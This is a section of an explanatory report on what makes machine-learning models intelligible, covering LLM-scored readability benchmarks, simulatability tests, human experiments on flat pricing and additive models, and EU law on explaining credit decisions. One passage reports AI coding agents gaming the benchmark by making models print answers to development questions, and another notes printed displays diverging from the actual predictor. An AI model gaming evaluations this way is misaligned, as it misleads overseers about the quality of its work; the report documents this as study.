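Ordinary linear regression scored highest of 16 existing methods, at 0.69, followed by a small decision tree at 0.66. TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, was the most accurate of the 16 but scored only 0.17. The leading version of boosted additive models scored 0.49. People usually read such a model by looking at its curves, but the language model received the curves as long lists of numbers.

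Singh and colleagues then had AI coding agents write new methods. An agent edited the program that fits and prints a model, measured the model's accuracy on 65 datasets and its score on 43 of the questions, and tried again. The agents produced 467 models in nine runs. Singh and colleagues ranked all the models by accuracy on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). One new model, HingeEBM, ranked at 0.19, close to TabPFN's 0.16, and scored 0.71 on the other 157 questions. Another ranked at 0.36 and scored 0.80. These two new models matched or beat linear regression's score and predicted more accurately. Linear regression and the small tree had ranks between 0.60 and 0.82.

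Part of this success comes from the text the models print. In eight of ten leading models, the agents had optimised the display separately from the predictor. HingeEBM, for example, can predict with a curve that bends at several points but print a single slope for it. If the predicted price rises by 5 per square metre for small flats and by 3 for large ones, the text might give a slope of 4. Unlike a rule list, the printed text may therefore differ from the model that makes the predictions. The tests partly guard against this, because they compare many answers with the fitted model's output. But they use artificial data, and the printed equation could be less accurate for a complicated real dataset.

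Some agents also cheated by making their models print the answers to the 43 questions used during development. Singh and colleagues detected this because those models did much worse on the other 157 questions.

The scores also depend on the reader. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4o, TabPFN's score fell from 0.17 to about zero and HingeEBM's fell to 0.50. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the text didn't contain the necessary information, whereas GPT-4o answered anyway and was sometimes right by chance, so TabPFN's earlier score may have been mostly luck. The two readers still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, and agents that developed new models with GPT-5.4 as the reader reached 0.73, compared with 0.69 for linear regression. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much weaker than current language models, so its mistakes don't show what software can't read today.

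Singh and colleagues also gave ten of the new models to four AI data analysts, which answered research questions about 13 datasets. GPT-4o graded the results against analyses by human experts, and the average grades rose by 8% to 73%. In data on mortgage applications, for instance, a printed coefficient drew the analysts' attention to a small effect of gender.

### Right answers without the explanation

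A language model may also predict an output correctly without using the text it is supposed to read. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of post-hoc explanations of text classifiers, such as models that infer someone's profession from a short biography or decide whether a film review is positive. A second language model, the simulator, read explanations of a classifier and then predicted the classifier's output for new texts.

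The classifier had mislabeled half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they had only a description of the task and the names of the labels, with no explanations or examples. To reach 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The same texts may have misled both the simulators and the classifier.

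Explanations raised the scores only slightly, and their quality seemed to matter little. In a test with the labels "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", one method linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed academic words such as "professor" as evidence against the label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped more when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mostly solve the original task themselves, although they do not claim that simulators ignore explanations completely.

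Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Class 1" prevents the simulator from answering from general knowledge, but an explanation can then score well by revealing what the names stand for. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that gave only the original label, such as "surgeon". It beat all the real explanation methods of the same kind, though it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such an empty explanation as a comparison, testing more cases where the classifier is wrong, and using several simulators.

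In a pilot study, Yuan and colleagues found that people, too, could answer questions about diabetes rules by intuition, so the researchers renamed features such as age and body mass index after minerals. Singh and colleagues' tests are less vulnerable to this problem because nobody has prior knowledge about features named x₀ and x₁. The models that printed the answers to the test questions are more like the explanation that only gave the label, since both earned points without describing how a model works.

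### Whether the reader has to be human

This report's definition of intelligibility requires that people can understand a model's rules, graphs or coefficients. Singh and colleagues think AI agents may come to do the vast majority of data analysis, and they want tools that agents can interpret. If they are right, intelligibility in this sense may matter less and less in practice.

Replacing "people" with "any reader" would make the definition too weak. Simulatability separates a short rule list from a large neural network only because human readers are slow and forgetful. An agent that can run code could perfectly predict the output of any model it has access to, such as TabPFN, by running it. Singh and colleagues prevent this by giving the reader only the printed text. This makes sense for measuring how much the text conveys, but it would be strange to call a model unintelligible to an agent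 because the researchers had not let the agent run it.

It seems better to keep the human definition and treat readability for software as a separate property, since the two can differ. Slack and colleagues' participants did much better with trees than with logistic regression, while GPT-4o did slightly better with linear regression than with a small tree. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the results are a reason not to assume that people will do well with a model because a language model does. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well their score measures readability for people.

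Whether human readability is still worth having depends on what people need to check. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a high risk score. The lawyer may want to verify the calculation and argue that a small correction to the client's record would change the result. An agent could do both within seconds, but its report would be a post-hoc explanation that the lawyer would have to trust. If the score comes from a table with five rows, the lawyer can check the agent's answer by hand. A company that only wants better sales forecasts can test them against actual sales, and may not need anyone to read the model. Being able to calculate an output also doesn't guarantee that a person will use it well. The flat-price experiments in "Whether seeing a model improves people's decisions" examine this.

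## Whether seeing a model improves people's decisions

Advocates of readable models hope that seeing how a model works will help people predict its output, rely on it when it is right, and overrule it when it is wrong, as the pneumonia researchers did with the asthma pattern. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this hope in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

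### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden formula

The participants were Americans who do small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. They estimated what flats on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, and most of them had help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat: its bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, maintenance fee, days on the market, and distances from the subway and a school. One version of the model used only two of these facts:

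price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added coefficients for the remaining six features. Some participants saw the coefficients, while others saw a black box. Both versions explained 82% of the variation in prices and, after rounding to the nearest $100,000, predicted the same price for every flat except one. Differences in people's behaviour therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

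The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The two-feature model was shown with its coefficients to 248 people and as a black box to 247. The eight-feature model was shown with its coefficients to 247 and as a black box to 256. The other 252 had no model. Participants practised on ten flats, learning the real price of each, and then priced twelve new ones. For each new flat, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the sale price themselves.

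The last two flats were unusual. Flat 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Flat 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced Flat 12 at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people, about 150 in each group, and divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused participants in the first. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes. A difference of one standard deviation would put the average person in one group ahead of about 84% of the other group.

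| Outcome | Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | Two visible coefficients against the other three groups with a model | 0.88 better | 0.98 better |
| Following the model on ordinary flats | Two visible coefficients against eight hidden ones | No significant difference (0.06) | No significant difference (0.06) |
| Correcting the model's error on flat 12 | Visible coefficients against hidden ones | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse |

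People who saw the two coefficients were much better at predicting the model's output, and in the first experiment they rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had a black box with eight features. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because people with a model made smaller errors than people without one, and the model alone made smaller errors still.

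On flat 12, people who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom were worse at correcting the error that this caused. Their estimates were closer to the inflated prediction by about $37,000 in the first experiment, where the prediction was $1.5 million, and by about $7,000 in the second, where it was about $150,000. These differences are modest, but they are the opposite of what advocates of readable models would expect. On flat 11, visible coefficients did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction, perhaps because a second bathroom is not odd enough to have that effect. That flat sold for $649,000, but the models priced it at $1.1 million or more, and people without a model came closer to the sale price than people who had one.

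People who saw all eight coefficients were less accurate on ordinary flats than every other group with a model, both at predicting the model's output and at estimating the real price. Each coefficient was as easy to follow as the two in the smaller model, yet people predicted the model better when they saw no coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, but they found the same result in both experiments. They suggest that the negative weight on the total number of rooms may have put people off. It corrected for the correlation between total rooms and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but a reader could easily take it for a mistake.

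### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two explanations for the result on flat 12. One is information overload, in which so many numbers on the screen keep people from noticing that a flat is unusual. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen or given. When people estimated the sale price, they could still see their earlier guess of what the model would predict. Those who knew the coefficients had often guessed the model's inflated price correctly, so the number they saw was high. Those with a black box had often assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and had guessed too low. They may therefore have priced flat 12 better partly because they misunderstood the model.

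The third experiment changed the order of events. About 1,000 people priced all twelve flats before they heard of any model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between people who saw a model with two visible coefficients and people who had a black box with eight features, or when the researchers attributed the black box's predictions to a human expert. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the errors on the unusual flats. Everyone had already looked at each flat without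 seeing a formula, and had their own first estimate in front of them.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and removed the anchor by not asking people to guess the model's output. It included flat 12 and a second invented flat, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model priced this second flat at $1.14 million. Half the participants saw a warning in red that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account.

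| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 12 | 0.37 worse | No difference |
| 350-square-foot flat | 0.35 worse | 0.16 worse, not significant |

The table shows how much worse people corrected the model's error when they could see its coefficients, again in standard deviations. Each of the four groups had about 200 people. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again did worse, so anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the warning, the harm disappeared for flat 12. The evidence is weaker for the smaller flat, where the remaining difference could be chance or a real effect of about half the size.

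These results are consistent with information overload but do not prove it. Two coefficients and a constant are not much information, and the warning told people what to do as well as what to notice. The warning would also have lowered the estimates of people who had seen the three bathrooms and accepted $350,000 for each as a good reason for the price. The researchers had considered this possibility before the first experiment, writing that people might follow a model more if they understood how it reached its predictions. Asking participants afterwards how many bathrooms the flat had would help distinguish people who overlooked the layout from people who found the formula persuasive.

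Readable coefficients did help the researchers. They designed the odd flats after seeing from the formula that extra bathrooms raised the predicted price too much, and they note that this flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. Someone searching a model for weaknesses has more reason to check how the bathroom coefficient would affect a strange flat than someone pricing one flat after another for a fixed fee. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until users request them, asking users for their own estimate first, and flagging unusual cases.

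### Data scientists reading additive models

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how people who build models for a living use readable ones. They used data from the 1994 American census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Caruana was again one of the researchers.

The researchers planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average, 38, as careless analysts sometimes do when values are missing. This made the model's predictions jump at age 38. They then watched eleven data scientists explore the model. Six used the graphs of an additive model, and five used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

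The data scientists noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Only four of the eleven questioned the jump at 38, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. One person looking at the additive model's graph said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person read the curve correctly but treated it as evidence that the pattern was real. The participants were confident, rating their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

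In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, 100 saw the additive model and 97 saw SHAP. Those with the additive model read their graphs more accurately and found the work less demanding, which gives some support for readable models. But few people in either group could explain what the score axis meant on the graph of a single feature. Only 1.9% described it accurately, and 7.5% did so in part. Almost half got it wrong, often because they took the score to be the model's prediction instead of one feature's contribution.

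Kaur and colleagues showed about half of their survey participants some displays with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were just as willing to deploy it as the others. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for use. Those with more experience of machine learning read the graphs better and were less willing to deploy the model, so training may help.

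That survey had no group without graphs. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added one in a preregistered experiment with 119 practitioners and the same census data. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model:

| | People | Correct answers | Average time | Reported effort (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made graphs | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes | 4.2 |
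| Additive model's graphs | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes | 3.3 |
| Additive model in an interactive dashboard | 22 | 41% | 3.3 minutes | 4.5 |

The scores with graphs are even worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so someone choosing at random would get 40%. Many people chose tempting wrong options, such as the answer that stood out most on the graph.

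The researchers attribute this to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. This differs from information overload. People with static graphs did not report being overwhelmed, and they reported less effort than people without graphs. The dashboard, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, increased effort without improving the answers.

The experiment compared people who were given an analysis with people who had to do one. Those without ready-made graphs had a different model, made of boosted trees, and could write code or open hints to produce explanations of it. The experiment therefore does not show that readable models are harder to understand than black boxes. It suggests that a graph can do harm by leading people to stop investigating early, even if the graph is accurate and they could have understood it with more time.

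### Learning from the model

The participants in these experiments had the model in front of them, whereas Michie's ultra-strong standard requires that studying a model improve people's own performance. Muggleton and colleagues turned this standard into an experimental test of comprehensibility in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recounts, their participants could not reliably work out a relational concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases after reading the definition a program had learned.

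A learned rule can also make people worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

where accuracy refers to new cases. A learned theory is beneficial to a group of people if the effect is positive, and harmful if it is negative.

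They tested this with the rules that a program had learned for noughts and crosses. A player has a "pair" when two of their marks share a line whose third square is empty. The rules, in words, are:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair. After your opponent has blocked it, you must be able to win in two moves.

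Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, showed no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, so the researchers disguised the game as a contest for islands and resources, with the same winning combinations but a different layout. They tested online workers before and after training, and analysed the 58 whose first scores were close to average. During training, everyone saw nine positions and learned which moves were right. Half also saw the program's rules, in words and pictures, applied to those positions.

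The 29 people who saw the rules became better than the other 29 at winning in two moves (p = 0.028). The rule for winning in one move made no difference. The rule for winning in three moves was the longest. It was correct and people could read all of it, but they did worse after studying it than before (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which develops Michie's older idea of a "human window". According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), the human window contained the programs whose demands on memory and calculation suit human minds. In the version for the island game, a rule must be short enough to learn and save the reader work. The program builds each clause of a rule from 32 possible combinations, so there are 32ⁿ possible rules with n clauses, or about a thousand for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion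 for the seven needed to win in three moves. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online workers rarely covered more than two clauses, and a small group of students rarely covered more than four. Partial knowledge of the three-move rule may have been worse than none. The rule for winning in one move is short, but it saves no work compared with looking for a completed line.

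This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same experiment they used to confirm them. The student group had only 13 people and showed no clear effect. A 2025 paper, also called *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, applied Michie's standard to explanations written by language models and concluded that these explanations were not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to ask about next.

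Michie's standard is a good test of whether people can learn from a model, but it would make a poor definition of intelligibility, because improvement depends on whether the rule is true and new to the reader as well as on whether the reader understands it. Anyone can understand the instruction to complete a line, but it fails the test because players already know it. The asthma rule would fail because it misleads doctors about new patients, however well they understand it.

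### The model, the display or the reader

A defender of readable models can reply that these experiments test the display and the readers instead of the model, since a formula is no less intelligible when someone displays it badly or gives it to people who have had only a few minutes' practice. Vaughan and Wallach, who worked on both the flat-price experiments and the survey of data scientists, partly agree. They write that studies must separate the effects of the model, the method of explaining it and the interface.

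Some of the evidence supports the defender. The same two-feature formula did harm on flat 12 in one experiment but not in another, where people had priced the flats first. A line of red text also removed the harm. Guidance can help readers too. In nine interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found that people mostly understood what an explanation stated, but invented answers when they wanted information it did not contain. Adding more explanations did not reliably correct them. In a second study, 316 people became better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a chatbot told them what an explanation could not support and then offered a more suitable one. But these were post-hoc explanations of a neural network that assessed credit applications, so the result may not apply to people reading rules or coefficients.

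Other evidence suggests that the model itself matters. The two-feature and eight-feature formulas appeared in the same kind of display and gave almost identical predictions, but people found it much harder to predict the output of the eight-feature formula. In the island game, explanations in the same style helped with the two-move rule but did harm with the three-move rule. Training could still matter. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching a long rule in small steps, which might make the explanations helpful.

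A better experiment would vary the model, the display and the readers' training. It would use at least two models that make the same predictions, show each in several displays, and train half the readers until they could state what every part of the model does. Everyone would then make decisions about ordinary and odd cases. If a different display or more training removed the errors, the model would not be the cause. If trained readers kept failing with one model in every display but succeeded with the other, the model would be the cause. Trained readers might also fail with both, which would mean that understanding a model is not enough for that kind of decision. The people who saw two coefficients come closest to this last case. They understood the formula in the sense the definition requires and were good at predicting the model, but they still gave too much weight to its price for flat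 12.

The defender's reply also risks making the definition too broad. If "can understand" allows for the best possible display and unlimited training, even a list of 200 rules qualifies, because someone could learn it in a few weeks. To exclude such a list, the definition would have to specify how much training and what kind of display it assumes.

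## What European law counts as an intelligible explanation

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some people a right to an intelligible explanation, and courts have had to decide what it must contain when the reader is an ordinary customer. Article 22 restricts decisions that computers make without human involvement and that seriously affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of credit. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can usually contest the result, give their own point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Article 15(1)(h) they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Article 12 requires the company to provide in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

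The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the dispute. The leading judgment on this right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the CJEU delivered on 27 February 2025.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

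D&B had scored CK and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had done enough. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court.

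D&B described a model that gives every feature the same weight, which is about as simple as a model can be, but its description was probably wrong as well as incomplete. The score it had given CK indicated very good credit, whereas the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what D&B had to disclose. The expert listed four things:

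- the personal data that D&B had used to form each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value, as when everyone in their thirties gets the same number of points

The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK. CK could then have recalculated her own score, much as a patient can add up the points for sleep apnea, and compared it with other people's. The Vienna court believed that no one could verify D&B's account without all this information, and it asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

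### The Court's reasoning

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ in meaning across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words meaning "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish emphasise importance. The English and German words can refer either to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so a clear explanation would not be enough if it were of no use to the person.

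The Court then considered what people need the information for. They need it mainly to contest an automated decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain a particular result.

The Court held that a company cannot meet this requirement merely by sending "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". But the company must still give an explanation, however complex its system is.

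The explanation must enable people to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the duty to explain the procedure also supports this addition. The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. A Swiss legal commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, calls this a good method and connects it with research on counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to differ to change the outcome.

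Suppose a lender starts everyone at 70 points, adds 2 for each year at their current address and takes off 30 if they have any unpaid bills. It accepts applicants who score at least 60. Someone who moved a year ago and has one unpaid bill scores 70 + 2 − 30 = 42. The lender could write, "Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 72 and we would have accepted you." An applicant who has paid the bill would then know what to dispute. The sentence would be just as easy to read if a neural network produced the scores, and the lender could write it after running the network twice, once with the unpaid bill and once without it.

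However, the applicant has to trust that sentence, whereas someone with the formula could check it. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court, had tried to address this problem in an opinion available on BAILII, a free case-law database. He agreed that companies need not disclose algorithms that people without technical expertise could not understand, though they may if they add an explanation. But he also called for a description of the method, the criteria and their weighting that is complete enough for people to verify that the result follows from them.

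The Court did not include this verification test in its answer. It did hold that D&B must explain how it obtained the actual result, and that the right covers an explanation of why that result differed from the score it gave CK. Her case shows why the Vienna court cared about verification. "Equal weighting" is short and clear, but a customer cannot tell that it is wrong.

### Trade secrets

The CJEU held that a company that believes a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance, because the interests must be weighed case by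 case.

This procedure partly makes up for the lack of a verification test, because officials can compare a company's explanation with its formula. It also means two readers may receive different documents about the same model. The authority may need the full formula to check whether D&B told the truth, while CK needs a short account of why the assessment went against her.

### Consequences for the definition

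Suppose D&B had used a linear model with 500 features. The proposed definition counts this model as intelligible if "understand" only means following it symbol by symbol. But D&B could not have met its duty to CK by sending her the 500 coefficients. Someone without technical training who wants to contest a decision needs more than the model in a readable form.

The definition and the Court arguably agree about complex formulas, since most people cannot understand them. They still differ on the detailed description of every step. Even if each step is perfectly clear, the description fails the Court's test because it is too long and leaves the customer to find out which steps mattered.

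The model doesn't have to be readable either, because the Court did not require companies to use simple models. They must explain their decisions however complicated the calculations are. A company could therefore use a black box and add a post-hoc explanation, as long as the explanation describes the procedure actually applied. That condition resembles Rudin's demand for faithfulness. But the Court did not say how closely an explanation has to match the model, and a lender could comply with a much looser match than Rudin would accept.

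The ruling is limited evidence against the definition, because the judges were interpreting a right of access to information, not defining a property of models. In the GDPR, "intelligible" describes how a company communicates with a person. A model can be intelligible to the engineers who built it even if a customer can't understand the company's letter. The ruling supports definitions that depend on the audience, but only for one audience with one aim.

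The Court also objected only to complex formulas and to "mere" communication, so some readable models might pass. Suppose a lender uses this rule list:

1. If the applicant has an unpaid bill, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant earns less than €1,000 a month, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

If the lender sent an applicant these three lines and the data it held about them, that would probably be enough of an explanation under European law. The applicant could see which fact led to the refusal and what would have changed the decision, and could check it without trusting the lender. The model itself can serve as the explanation only because it is short, and a list of 200 rules in the same form would probably not be enough.

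### How courts and authorities have applied the ruling

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority warned the credit agencies' trade association in a circular that the standard was now high (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It expected that a general description of the scoring method would not be enough, and it required explanations to address the individual's own case.

The regional court in Bayreuth, Germany (Landgericht, or LG, Bayreuth) gave much more specific instructions in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). Several banks had refused a woman small loans, mostly of €2,500 to €3,000, after obtaining her scores from a credit agency. The court ordered the agency to disclose each score, the data behind it, and what the score would have been without each item of data. It rejected the agency's claim to secrecy and awarded the woman €3,000 in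 compensation.

The Bayreuth order deals with results that have several sufficient reasons, which are also a problem for explanations of decision trees. In the invented score above, the lender takes off 30 points in total, whether an applicant has one unpaid bill or several. If an applicant has two, removing either one leaves the score at 42, so the lender could truthfully report that neither bill made a difference. Under the order, an agency must group similar items that have no effect individually and report the score without the whole group, which here is 72.

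The solution is incomplete because it covers only similar items. If the lender deducted 30 points once for an unpaid bill, a past insolvency or both, an applicant with both might still be told that neither had mattered, because removing just one would not change the score. The order also does not define leaving an item out. Dropping the points for one year at the current address lowers the applicant's score from 42 to 40. Replacing that year with an average of, say, ten years raises it to 60, which is enough for a loan. Both results are correct under the same formula, but they give the applicant opposite impressions of how the recent move affected the decision.

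Other decisions have required explanations but specified them in less detail. In September 2025, the Austrian authority ruled against the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated rating had prevented someone from getting an energy contract. The agency and the energy company must now provide a comprehensible explanation, according to *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* (2025) by noyb, a privacy organisation that supported the complainant. PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered the credit agency Schufa to explain the factors behind an individual score and their weighting.

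Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. A mail-order company had obtained a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court ruled that he was entitled to an explanation because such scores can influence decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in June 2026. It held that the right applies only when an automated decision has significantly affected the person, which the lower court had not established. People therefore cannot use the right just to find out how a credit model works.

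### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two provisions on explanation for systems it classifies as high-risk. The National Law Review notes that these systems include AI for credit assessment. Article 13 requires companies that supply such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisations that use it, called deployers, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for businesses from agentliability-eu, notes that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones.

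| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the information | The person affected | The deployer, such as a bank | The person affected |
| What they should understand | The logic of an automated decision | The system's output and how to use it | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Date of application | 2018 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026 |

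None of these provisions requires a model to be readable. A bank employee could meet the aim of Article 13 by knowing what a score of 42 means, how reliable it is and when to disregard it, without seeing the formula.

Article 13 was due to apply to credit assessment from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

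The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but few people may be able to use it yet. Under another amended provision, the Act covers high-risk systems that were already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Read literally, this provision exempts existing systems from Article 86 too, so if a bank refuses a customer credit in late 2026 on the basis of an existing scoring system, the customer would still have to rely on the GDPR. CDBF expects that the judgment in CK's case could help courts decide what Article 86 requires.

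## Whether reading a model amounts to understanding its reasoning

The invented lender's score adds points for years at the same address and subtracts points for unpaid bills. One applicant scored 42 and needed 60. Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but whether it counts as the model's reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

When a model refuses someone a loan, its "reasoning" can mean three things. The first is the computation that leads from the applicant's details to the refusal. The second is the pattern in the data that the computation uses. For example, the lender's records might show that people who had moved recently missed more payments, perhaps because they moved after losing a job or because their bills went to the old address. The third is the reasons that would justify the decision, such as evidence that this applicant is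 unlikely to repay.

| Meaning of "reasoning" | Question about the loan | What a reader learns from the point score |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | How do the applicant's details lead to 42? | The complete answer |
| Regularity | Why do recent movers miss more payments? | Only that the model favours people who stay put |
| Justification | Is a recent move a good reason to refuse someone? | Only which facts to argue about |

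Lipton (2017) similarly argues in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining what it depends on in the world. Lipton thinks nearly the opposite is true of human decision-makers. A loan officer can say why a job loss makes repayment less likely, even though she cannot list the weights in her head. Lipton adds that if people want the decision-maker to know what a loan is, no technique for interpreting a supervised model can help, because the model has no such knowledge.

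Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, distinguishes how a model computes an output from what justifies it. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the same title, Krishnan compares a causal account of a neural network's output to the answer of someone who, when asked for their reasons, describes how their neurons are firing. That answer is clearly not a justification. A point score is easier to mistake for one because its steps mention unpaid bills, which people do give as a reason for refusing credit.

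### The argument against the definition

The gap between the computation and the other two meanings suggests an argument that readable form is not sufficient for intelligibility:

1. A model is intelligible only if people who understand everything written in it also understand its reasoning.
2. To understand a model's reasoning, people must know what regularity it exploits and whether that regularity justifies the decision.
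3. People can understand every rule, graph or coefficient in a model without knowing either of these things.
4. Therefore, some models are not intelligible even though people understand their rules, graphs or coefficients.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is well supported. The pneumonia researchers understood the asthma rule before they knew what lay behind it, and a coefficient may belong to a suppressor that only corrects another feature. Even experts can be in this position. Cosmologists use short formulas to describe how dense a halo of dark matter is at different distances from its centre. Gambhir and colleagues point out that physicists know how each parameter changes the curve but cannot explain why the curve has that shape. They also imagine an algorithm that extracts this formula for gravitational energy from data:

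V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

The formula consists of Newton's term followed by a new one. Newton could have read the formula at once, but he would still have had to decide whether the new term was a quirk of the algorithm, a reason to distrust the model or a sign that his theory was incomplete.

Premise 2 is much more doubtful, especially the part about justification. Two people can agree on everything the loan score does and on why recent movers miss payments, yet disagree about whether it is fair to refuse them credit. At most one of them is right, but it would be odd to say the other doesn't understand the model. Justification also depends on what people use the model for. Caruana thought the same unedited pneumonia model was good for insurers to use but dangerous for doctors to use.

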